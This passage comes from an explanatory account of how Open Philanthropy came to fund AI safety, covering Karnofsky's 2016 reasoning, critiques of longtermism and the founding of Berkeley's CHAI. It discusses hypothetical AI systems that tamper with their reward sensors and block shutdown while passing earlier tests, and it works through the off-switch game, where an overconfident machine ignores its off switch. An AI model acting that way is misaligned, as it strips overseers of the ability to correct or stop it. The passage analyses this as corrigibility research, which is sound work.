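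Later that year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger of losing control of such an AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it before its release. He thought it made much the same case as the Institute, but more carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won praise from public figures, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that the alignment problem was real. Karnofsky did not see any AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents to argue against the book.

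The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Karnofsky's team paused its investigation to wait for the conference and sent two people. An open letter after the conference called for research to keep AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. The institute's *2015 a year in review* describes how the conference also inspired economists and business leaders to write their own letter about AI's effect on the economy.

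Karnofsky knew that the researchers' letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. But he concluded from the conference that experts had no strong, unstated counterarguments. They had been silent because they had not thought about the question, which no academic field was responsible for. This removed his main reason for dismissing the risk, though experts who had not studied the question could not confirm that the risk was large either. Progress in machine learning weakened his other objection, because the methods that were succeeding seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and produced systems whose workings were hard to inspect.

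He now worried that he had come too late, because Musk's gift might mean the field was no longer neglected. In March 2015, Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first among global catastrophic risks and listed AI as a second priority, alongside geoengineering and solar storms.

A competition for research grants soon gave some evidence on whether the field was neglected. The Future of Life Institute offered about $6 million of Musk's money and received nearly 300 applications. Open Philanthropy sent staff to follow the selection, concluded that good proposals would go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. The combined money paid for 37 projects. The staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but they wanted to avoid discouraging talented academics who were new to the field.

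### The 2016 decision

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, May 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. An AI that could do most of the world's full-time jobs, at about the cost of employing people, would probably qualify. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. He was fairly confident that a full investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1 percent.

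Expert surveys gave him some support. In the one he found most useful, researchers estimated when there would be a 10 percent chance of roughly human-level AI. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he suspected that most of the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on long technical discussions with three friends who worked on AI: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were early in their careers, and he acknowledged that they were not representative of the profession.

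Karnofsky applied the three criteria the same month in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He rated the cause extremely high on importance, because transformative AI could cause a global catastrophe through misuse or accident. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but he thought the stakes made up for the low probability. He also considered the cause highly neglected. Only a few organizations worked on it, most of them connected to effective altruism, and Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit.

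He worried most about tractability, because work on a technology that might be decades away could easily be useless. But he had come to think that researchers could already start on some of the problems. For example, a capable enough system trained to maximize a reward signal could get the highest possible reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from shutting the system down. The system might do this only once it had learned a great deal about the world, so it could pass every earlier test. Even if early work on such problems failed, it would train people who might be useful later.

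Open Philanthropy at first committed more senior staff time than money, because few projects were ready to fund, though the grant that founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI followed within months. Karnofsky also published his doubts: his advisers and the effective altruism community might be an echo chamber, and AI companies might end up doing all the useful safety work themselves. To test his views, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, making a particular effort to find skeptics, and spoke to 25. It met fewer strong skeptics than it expected, but this is only limited reassurance because a few prominent researchers whom the staff thought might be highly skeptical declined to talk.

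Some of his colleagues were not convinced. Alexander Berger, who spent most of his career there on global health and wellbeing, now runs Coefficient Giving. In its annual letter in March 2026, he wrote that he had been glad others were working on AI, but had at first doubted that the work was as important or as tractable as they thought. For several years he half expected AI progress to slow, and each year it did not. He concluded that people who expected very capable AI soon had made much better predictions than he had.

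Their success is evidence that AI will have large effects and that the cause is therefore important. It does not show that they are right about loss of control, or that donors can do much about it. Berger's view of tractability changed for a different reason. By early 2025, his technical safety team had found that more capable models made it easier to run useful experiments. The team judged that the field now lacked money and people rather than promising lines of research, and it more than tripled its grants that year.

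### The size of the future

Karnofsky's case in 2016 depended largely on what might happen within 20 years. Many longtermists make the more ambitious argument that nearly all the value at stake lies in later generations.

Bostrom gave a well-known version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives in expectation. He considered this figure conservative because it leaves out space settlement. On these numbers, existential risk is important enough to outweigh almost any shortfall in tractability or neglectedness. The argument is also open to the charge of fanaticism.

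David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that future people count as much as present ones, and disputes the arithmetic. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he starts with a simple model. Each century that humanity survives has value v, and each century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the whole future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

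If existential risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as a single century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which adds up to v/r. Multiplying the two gives the value of the project:

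f × r × v/r = f × v

A project that removed a tenth of this century's risk would be worth a tenth as much as one century, and a project that removed all of it would be worth as much as one century. These values don't depend on the size of the risk. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but the people it saves will probably not survive long, because they face the same danger again in the next century.

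This is awkward for longtermists, because many of those who most want to fund work on reducing existential risk also believe the risk is high. They can avoid this result by arguing that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every century afterward. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 20 centuries instead of a tenth of a century. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts 10 centuries, the same project is worth about 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts 20, about 0.4.

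A well-aligned superhuman AI might protect humanity from every later threat, which is one possible reason to expect the period of danger to be short. Thorstad replies that longtermists need to show that the risk will fall soon and by several orders of magnitude, and then stay low, and he does not think they have. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect people from an asteroid, but not necessarily from a hostile AI.

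His *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024) objects to calculations like Bostrom's more directly. Bostrom's one millionth of a percentage point is a bigger change than it sounds because it refers to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be below about 2 in a million. A project that reduces only this century's risk falls far short of that. Thorstad also objects to assuming that future populations will be as large as the Earth can support.

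Preventing extinction can still be a good use of money for a donor who doesn't count the vast number of people who might live in the future. About 8 billion people are alive now. If a $1 billion program reduced the chance of their all being killed by 0.01 percentage points, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, compared with about $5,500 for bednets. If the reduction were 0.001 points, the cost would be $12,500 each and bednets would be the better choice. Nobody can measure effects that small, so the donor has to judge what safety research achieves. The decision is then similar to that for many other speculative grants, and a small chance of success is no longer enough to justify funding.

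### Present harms and the TESCREAL critique

Other critics think the cause itself reflects the wrong priorities. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of superhuman AI, and much of the concern about its dangers, to a family of related ideologies. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The less familiar of these movements mostly look forward to technology that transforms human beings or spreads intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres connected the family to the eugenics of the early 20th century through a shared interest in ranking intelligence and improving the species. They also argued that it promises a utopia while warning of an apocalypse, and that the warning encourages its followers to build powerful AI before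 anyone else does.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) build on this critique, arguing that people who worry about the whole species treat harm to one part of it as minor, and that AI safety has left racism against Black people out of its definition of catastrophe. They point to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who, when asked about harms such as biometric surveillance, replied that other issues won't matter once everyone is extinct. They also observe that most AI companies' safety frameworks require action over biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but not over racial discrimination. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

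Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race. That figure partly reflects the method, because each paper could belong to only one category and the definition of ethics included discrimination. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore usually count as ethics, even if the bias was dangerous.

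The practical objection is that money, talent and attention go to speculative disasters instead of to people whom AI systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the distraction argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Their study of 6,442 papers shows that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work apart, with about 83 percent of the collaborations they measured linking researchers from the same field. They also describe a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusivity can be too vague to turn into changes to a model.

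A divide between the fields does not show that one takes resources from the other. That would require evidence of where the money and attention would otherwise have gone. Moskovitz and Tuna's main alternatives to AI safety have been causes such as malaria and farm animal welfare, not research on algorithmic discrimination. The fields may still compete for attention, since a legislature has time for only a few AI bills. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. The experiments did not test what legislators or funders do.

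The argument from ideology is also limited. An idea can have disreputable origins and still be true, and people with no attachment to any of the seven movements also fear losing control of AI. The criticism is strongest against those who value AI safety for the sake of an enormous future population, because by that standard almost any harm to a group living now looks small. It is much weaker against someone who wants to prevent a disaster that would kill people of every race in the next 20 years.

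*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) says that the AI safety field responded to criticism of its narrowness by taking in more work on governance and on how AI systems behave within organizations and society. Even so, the technical researchers surveyed for the paper placed less value on studying people directly than other researchers did. Torres has only become more hostile, calling effective altruism a "dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (September 2026) and warning that Anthropic's stock market debut would bring the movement billions of dollars.

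### Whether AI safety is still neglected

Anthropic began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Within days, Jacob Davis argued in Jacobin that AI safety fails effective altruism's own tests of neglectedness and tractability (*Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, 2026). He called Anthropic a leading AI safety organization and wrote that few problems in history had been less neglected economically. He also argued that the problem is not currently tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making AI safe.

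In the framework, neglectedness depends on how much people already spend on solving the problem. Anthropic's valuation doesn't measure this, because it reflects what investors think the company's future profits from selling AI are worth. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion in the offering, more than 500 times what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025. If most of the $81.3 billion goes into making AI more capable, the offering could make safety more neglected relative to the size of the danger.

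That reply is weaker because no one can cleanly separate spending on safety from spending on AI. Davis points out that some of the best-known safety research has also made AI more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Companies will pay for such work without help from donors, and a donor who funds it may do harm if the work speeds up dangerous systems.

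In a 2026 thread on the effective altruists' forum, *The AI people have been right a lot*, one commenter doubted that the AI safety movement had made much difference to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because companies have commercial reasons to do it anyway. A reply compared citation counts for recent papers with an outside rating of companies' safety practices. Even a close match would not show what the companies would have done without the movement. The argument that AI safety is neglected is therefore stronger for research that companies have little reason to fund than for the field as a whole.

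It may also weaken soon. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, it would be more than $1 billion. In the invented example above, an extra $1 million does about a tenth as much good when existing spending is $1 billion as when it is $100 million. But the money has not arrived. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes the new donors will choose.

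Davis's claim about tractability has some support from inside the field. According to *Have we already lost?*, a post from April 2026, none of the ambitious research programs that aimed to solve large parts of the alignment problem has had major success. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives a more mixed assessment, arguing that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to keep up with the rising stakes.

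But a cause can be tractable without a complete plan. In the invented example, doubling the spending solves only 2 percent of the problem, yet it can still be an excellent use of money. Whether this is true of AI safety depends on what partial progress is worth. If each better test or safeguard makes a catastrophe somewhat less likely, donors have good reason to fund it. But some of the most pessimistic researchers believe the first superhuman system will be safe only if its alignment is almost perfect, in which case most partial progress will be worth little.

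## Choosing whom to fund: the founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI

In 2016 there were too few groups in AI safety for Open Philanthropy to simply rank applicants, so that August it funded the creation of a new research center at the University of California, Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Its leader was Stuart Russell, whose agreement with Bostrom had helped to change Karnofsky's mind about the risk. The grant is easier to examine than most because Open Philanthropy published its reasons, Russell's planned budget and a forecast before the center's results were known.

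### The grant of August 2016

Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years. An article from that September, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, called it the organization's biggest grant to the field so far. The grant was nearly five times what Open Philanthropy had added to the Future of Life Institute's research competition a year earlier.

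Russell co-wrote one of the most widely used textbooks on AI. Seven other professors joined him as founding investigators and collaborators. The computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan. All eight already had university posts, so the grant did not have to create senior jobs for them.

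Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.11 million a year, more than half of the first year's budget but only about 16 percent of the eventual annual budget, so he would have to raise most of the money for a full-sized center elsewhere.

Russell had three other sources of money for his own research and his students. The Future of Life Institute was providing about $340,000, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, about $280,000. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, was providing about $1.5 million over ten years. Russell had already committed most of this money or soon would. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The agency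 would not decide until some months after January 2017, and competition for such grants was fierce, so Open Philanthropy decided the size of its own grant without waiting.

### Why Open Philanthropy chose Russell

Open Philanthropy wanted an academic center for AI safety. It expected the center to make it much easier for researchers to learn about the subject and perhaps build a career in it, and to give people already working on safety more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would establish safety research as a normal part of machine learning.

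History seemed to offer some support for this plan. Open Philanthropy was studying how philanthropists had built new fields, and its impression was that the successful philanthropists had very often funded academic centers. Like Karnofsky's examples of philanthropic hits, this is weak evidence without a count of the failures.

Another reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it thought Russell communicated well and had a good reputation throughout the field. AI researchers who ignored the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might listen to Russell, whose textbook they had studied. But a center built around one professor depends heavily on his health, interests and standing.

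Open Philanthropy also believed that long-term support would make it easier for Russell to recruit. A doctorate often takes five years or more, and a professor with funding for only one year can't safely promise a student a place.

### The forecast

Open Philanthropy had begun to record numerical forecasts with its grants. For this one, it gave a 50 percent chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would consider the center's reputation reasonably good.

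The forecast would come true only if the center both earned a good reputation and reached the spending target. If the staff thought a good reputation was 80 percent likely, for example, they must have thought a center with a good reputation had a 62.5 percent chance of also reaching the target. The grant supplied only $1.11 million a year, so the center would probably need almost $900,000 a year from other donors. The forecast was a reasonable test of whether the center would grow, but it could not show whether the research was any good, because spending is a cost and the funder's own advisers were judging the center's reputation.

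Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that the investigator who made a forecast usually also scores it, often when the grant comes up for renewal. He gives totals for the whole organization but no separate score for CHAI. Other evidence suggests that the forecast came true. The deadline was August 2018, and at the end of that year the center had a budget of around $3 million for 2019. Its researchers had also published at several leading AI conferences.

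The timing is somewhat uncertain, because a 2019 budget doesn't prove that the center was already spending at a rate of $2 million a year in August 2018. In any case, one result is almost no evidence of the accuracy of a forecaster who gave even odds.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

CHAI's research began with a criticism of the way engineers usually build AI. In what Russell calls the standard model, designers give a machine a fixed objective and assume they have stated it completely and correctly. For example, a social media company may set its software to maximize engagement, and the software will do so even if this makes the public more extreme and less civil.

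*Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) describes an alternative with three principles. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. It is explicitly uncertain about what they prefer, and it treats what they do as evidence of their preferences.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning expresses these principles mathematically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and learns which behavior earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches someone and infers what reward that person seems to be pursuing. But a machine that watches people drink coffee should learn to bring them coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, worked on this problem with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. In a June 2016 paper, they addressed it by treating the person and the machine as partners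 in a game.

At each step t of the game, the world is in some state s, the human takes an action h and the machine takes an action r. These actions affect which state comes next. A quantity θ (theta) describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the machine starts with only a prior probability for each value that θ might have. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, h, r; θ), and both try to maximize its expected total:

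E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Since the machine's reward depends on θ, the machine has a reason to find out what the human wants. The human has a reason to teach it, because both do better once it knows.

Teaching can mean acting differently than one would alone. Suppose a gardener values each rose at 0.55 and each tomato plant at 0.45. She puts in two plants while her machine watches, and the machine then plants 80 roses, 80 tomato plants or 45 of each. Alone, she would plant two roses, worth 1.10 to her. The machine might take this as a strong preference and plant 80 roses, worth 44. If she instead plants one of each, worth 1.00, the machine can infer that she likes them about equally and plant 45 of each, worth 45. She loses 0.10 on her own planting but gains 1 on the machine's.

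Later work at the center extended the idea to written objectives. Inverse reward design treats the objective a designer writes down as noisy evidence of what the designer wants, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. A robot that meets something absent from its training then has reason to distrust the written objective and act cautiously.

### The off-switch game

The center's best-known result is about whether a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to resist, since it can't achieve much once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed in *The Off-Switch Game*, first posted in November 2016, that the machine's uncertainty about human preferences can remove this reason.

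In the game, a machine is considering an action that people may or may not want. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the human free to press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The machine's options then have these expected values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to a human who always judges rightly: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

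Deferring is best because the human has information the machine lacks and stops the action exactly when it would do harm. The machine therefore leaves the switch alone without needing a separate rule telling it to obey.

This does not depend on the particular numbers. If U is the unknown value of the action, a machine that decides for itself can get the larger of E[U] and 0. A machine that defers to a perfect judge gets E[max(U, 0)], which is never smaller. The two are equal only when the machine has nothing to learn from the human's decision, for example when it is already certain that the action is good.

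Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − e, and a bad one with probability e:

Value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

| Human error rate | Acting at once | Switching off | Deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
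| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the human errs 40 percent of the time, deferring is worth no more than acting at once, and at higher error rates the machine does better by ignoring the human. That threshold equals the probability that the action is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a machine inclined to act benefits from deferring only if the human would err less often than the machine. A machine that is 99 percent sure of its plan would therefore defer only to someone who errs less than 1 percent of the time.

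### Objections to the research

The machine in this game defers only because it is uncertain, and it may be overconfident. Suppose the action has a 60 percent chance of being good, but a design error leads the machine to estimate 99 percent. The human errs 5 percent of the time. By the machine's estimate, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.5.

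Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2017 in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. He constructed cases in which a mistake in the machine's model of human values removes its reason to follow a shutdown command. He wanted researchers to look for methods that would make a machine shut down even if only one small, verified part of it worked correctly.

Russell concedes that a machine with the wrong prior could come to believe, incorrectly, that it knows human preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. He calls the paper a partial solution. However, Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation for donors, credits the center with a proof that its method leads to systems that are "necessarily deferential to humans". The arithmetic above shows why this claim is too strong.

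Even a machine with a good prior will become more certain as it learns. At some point it may correctly conclude that it knows better than the human and that ignoring the off switch would do more good. But the people holding the switch could not easily tell this machine from one that was confident and wrong, which is the kind they most need to be able to switch off.

Another objection is that a machine cannot learn what people want from their behavior alone. Someone who wants to lose weight but keeps eating doughnuts may like doughnuts more than they admit, or may lack self-control. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that almost any set of preferences will fit what a person does, given the right assumptions about how that person is irrational. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the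 simplest ones are usually absurd. Designers therefore have to build in some assumptions about people, and those assumptions may be wrong.

CHAI's researchers have looked for ways around this. In one project, they estimated people's mistaken beliefs on a task where the goal was known, then used those estimates to infer people's goals on a new task. Russell says early studies with human participants confirmed that people are more complicated than simple models allow, but showed that progress was possible. These experiments were small and a long way from inferring what people want for society.

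The basic game also has only one human. A real system would affect many people who want different things, and somebody would have to decide how much each person's wishes count. The economist John Harsanyi had proved a theorem about combining people's preferences, and CHAI's early work on this problem extended it to people who disagree about the facts. The extended theorem can help people negotiate over what a shared system should do, but it doesn't settle what would be fair.

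The most practical criticism is that companies do not build their leading systems this way. In 2020 CHAI said it was only in the first phase of turning its model into a practical and safe framework, and it repeated the sentence unchanged two years later. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies have used widely, also relies on people's judgments to infer what they want. But engineers commonly turn those judgments into a single estimate of the reward and train the system to maximize it, which is close to the fixed objective Russell warned about.

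These objections are strong reasons to doubt that Open Philanthropy bought a solution to the alignment problem, but weaker reasons to oppose the grant, because its main purpose was to build a field. The off-switch paper gave researchers a precise model for seeing which assumptions mattered, and Carey could not have written his reply without such a model to criticize.

### Renewals and growth

Open Philanthropy continued to support the center. It gave $200,000 in November 2019 for research by graduate students and postdocs, and renewed its main grant in 2021. It also gave money to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that works with university researchers, to hire engineers and set up a computing cluster for CHAI.

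| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Launch, 2016, over five years | $5,555,550 |
| Student and postdoc research, 2019, over two years | $200,000 |
| Renewal, 2021, over five years | $11,955,246 |
| Engineers, through BERI | $250,000 |
| Computing cluster, through BERI | $1,126,160 |
| Total | $19,086,956 |

The renewal figure is Open Philanthropy's, as updated in April 2024. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. The three direct grants now add up to $17.7 million, so the update seems to have added about $600,000. The total is somewhat higher than the table shows, because Open Philanthropy had also supported BERI's work with CHAI before it paid for the engineers.

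The renewal was worth $2.39 million a year, more than twice the original grant but only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had once planned to spend.

By September 2020 CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of five. Its annual workshop grew from 30 people in 2017 to 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. Just over half of the 2020 participants reported that the workshop had led them to make significant changes to their work. That is encouraging, but people tend to speak well of an event they chose to attend, and nobody checked what the participants did afterward.

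*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) counts 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Some had little to do with loss of control, because the center's researchers also studied how robots learn, how social media systems choose what people see, and how to test language models. The count therefore shows that CHAI was productive, but it doesn't measure how much safety research the funding paid for.

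Much of the center's influence came through Russell. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) explained the problem of control to a general audience, and in 2021 he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, which reached tens of millions of listeners. The 2020 edition of his textbook, used at almost 1,500 universities, describes the risks of giving machines fixed objectives and the basic principles of CHAI's alternative. He might well have written both books without the center, but its researchers produced much of the technical work that the textbook describes.

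In 2026 Russell still directs CHAI, with Mark Nitzberg as executive director. It remains a Berkeley research center working on safety methods for advanced AI, and also has faculty at Cornell, Michigan and Princeton. The five-year grant from 2021 ends this year.

### Where the alumni went

CHAI's most important contribution may be the people it trained, since Open Philanthropy hoped above all that more researchers would enter the field. Hadfield-Menell became an assistant professor at MIT. Russell believes Hadfield-Menell was the first person to get a faculty job at a major university after a job talk on the risks of misaligned AI. Jaime Fernández Fisac went to Princeton after a year at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Rohin Shah joined DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, as a research scientist on its safety team. Others went to Stanford, Cornell Tech, Oregon State University and Cruise, which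 was developing self-driving cars.

These jobs are impressive, but Berkeley has one of the strongest AI laboratories in the world, and its graduates often get such jobs. For a field-builder, it matters more whether CHAI changed what these people worked on.

Shah is the best evidence that it did. He was studying the theory of programming languages when he switched to AI safety and joined the center in 2017. The following year he started the Alignment Newsletter, which grew to more than 1,700 subscribers. By 2020 he and his team had summarized almost 1,500 papers for it. He might have found another way into the field without CHAI, but doctoral students could make that switch in only a few places.

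The evidence for some of the others is weaker. Fisac became interested through a course that Russell and Dragan taught in the spring of 2016, before the grant. CHAI also lists Dorsa Sadigh, now a professor at Stanford, as an alumna. She was a student in another Berkeley laboratory, came to the center through a collaboration with Dragan, and finished her doctorate in 2017. By CHAI's count, 33 of the 44 papers she published between July 2016 and 2020 were related to its goals, but many were about robots and self-driving cars, which she might have studied anyway.

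The center also attracted people who had not yet chosen a subject. Members of Berkeley's admissions committee for AI noticed more and more applicants mentioning CHAI, and a record six new doctoral students joined the center in the autumn of 2020. Open Philanthropy had predicted this in 2016, though concern about AI was growing everywhere in those years and would have brought in some of these students without a center.

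### Would the center have existed without the grant?

Russell's own research would almost certainly have continued without the grant, because he had a professorship, about $2.1 million from other funders and a course on human-compatible AI. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared two months before the grant, so Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for the central idea. The same four people wrote the off-switch paper, which appeared only three months after the grant.

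The case is different for the center. Open Philanthropy understood that Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide that soon. It had talked with him several times about supporting his work, but they began to discuss a center concretely only after Open Philanthropy had made AI risk a priority for 2016. Both sides had an interest in believing that the grant was necessary, but none of the existing grants was nearly large enough to pay for what Russell planned.

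The National Science Foundation was the most plausible alternative funder. A successful bid would have brought in $700,000 to $1 million a year, not much less than Open Philanthropy's $1.11 million. Russell could then have opened a smaller center about a year later, so the effect of Open Philanthropy's grant would have been an earlier start and a larger budget. If the bid had a 15 percent chance of success, to take an invented figure, there was an 85 percent chance that without the grant he would have had to keep looking for funding.

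He might have found another funder within a few years, since interest in AI safety was rising quickly. The center's later fundraising doesn't show whether he would have, because Open Philanthropy's support affected how much other donors gave. By the end of 2017 CHAI had enough money that it was not looking for more, and at least one donor who admired its work gave elsewhere for that reason.

The grant most likely allowed an academic center to open several years earlier than one otherwise would have, when the field had very few. Students who began in 2017 were ready to lead their own research groups by the early 2020s, when AI became far more capable and the field needed people to supervise newcomers. A center that opened in 2020 would have produced its first graduates too late to help with that.

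### How far it was an effective altruist project

CHAI's money came largely from effective altruists. Besides Open Philanthropy's $17.1 million, the EA Forum's page lists nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on humanity's long-term survival, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave 95 percent of the combined sum, though not of CHAI's whole budget, because the page leaves out funders such as the Leverhulme Trust.

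Several people at the center had ties to other AI safety and effective altruism organizations. Andrew Critch took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch the center and became its first research scientist in 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. Russell sat on the institute's advisory board. Several of CHAI's students and staff talked with people interested in AI safety at effective altruism conferences, and one doctoral student, Adam Gleave, volunteered with 80,000 Hours.

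The movement's grantmakers also relied on one another's opinions. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CHAI partly because Open Philanthropy did. On technical research, it deferred to Daniel Dewey, who investigated some of Open Philanthropy's grants to the center. It also repeated the claim that Russell was more focused on extreme risks than any equally senior mainstream researcher, which it took from Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page. The two recommendations therefore largely reflected the same judgment. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

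Russell hardly mentions effective altruism in his account of the center. In his reports, he says that it exists to solve the problem of keeping control of AI, and describes its funders as independent donors who share that objective. He wanted the center's ideas to become the normal approach to AI rather than stay confined to what he called a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community", so the center sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences.

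CHAI also worked on problems that effective altruist funders rarely prioritize, such as the effect of AI on jobs. Russell campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons, and he argued that the center's work mattered for current AI as well as for more powerful future systems.

Effective altruists made the center possible and supplied some of its early staff, but they did not come up with its main idea or direct its research. Open Philanthropy chose Russell largely because he was an established scientist from outside the movement. A center that looked like part of effective altruism would have been much less useful for persuading other AI researchers to take the risk seriously.

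## Dividing the money: funders, methods and amounts

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to help create a grantee because so few existed. In 2025 its technical AI safety team alone made more than 200 grants, and several smaller funders were choosing among some of the same applicants. No donor can study that many projects personally. In *Projects, People and Processes*, Karnofsky (2017) wrote that donors instead judge each project on the case their staff make for it, choose people and trust those people's judgment, or set up a process and follow its results. Most funders combine these methods, and AI safety funders do so in very different ways.

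### Coefficient Giving: calls for proposals and staff review

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees themselves. In early 2025 the technical AI safety team also published a call for proposals describing several kinds of research it wanted to fund. Proposals submitted through an open call can skip some of the early internal steps.

An investigator asks what work the applicant will do, what could go wrong, and how the applicant would use grants of different sizes. The last answer gives a rough idea of the value of additional funding. *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) adds questions about the group's leadership, its place among similar organizations, and the investigator's own reservations and predictions.

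The investigator's manager and senior leaders then usually decide within one or two weeks. According to Coefficient Giving, the median American nonprofit in 2024 waited 22 days from approval to payment, and the median foreign university waited 76. The investigation takes the longest, and can last four to six months for a complex grant. After payment, the investigator typically checks on progress about every six months, but most grantees don't have to write formal reports.

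Some senior staff can make "discretionary" grants from a small pool without the standard approval. Open Philanthropy let a program officer use up to 10 percent of their grantmaking this way, subject to basic checks. This suits hits-based giving, since a committee might reject the strange projects that could become big successes.

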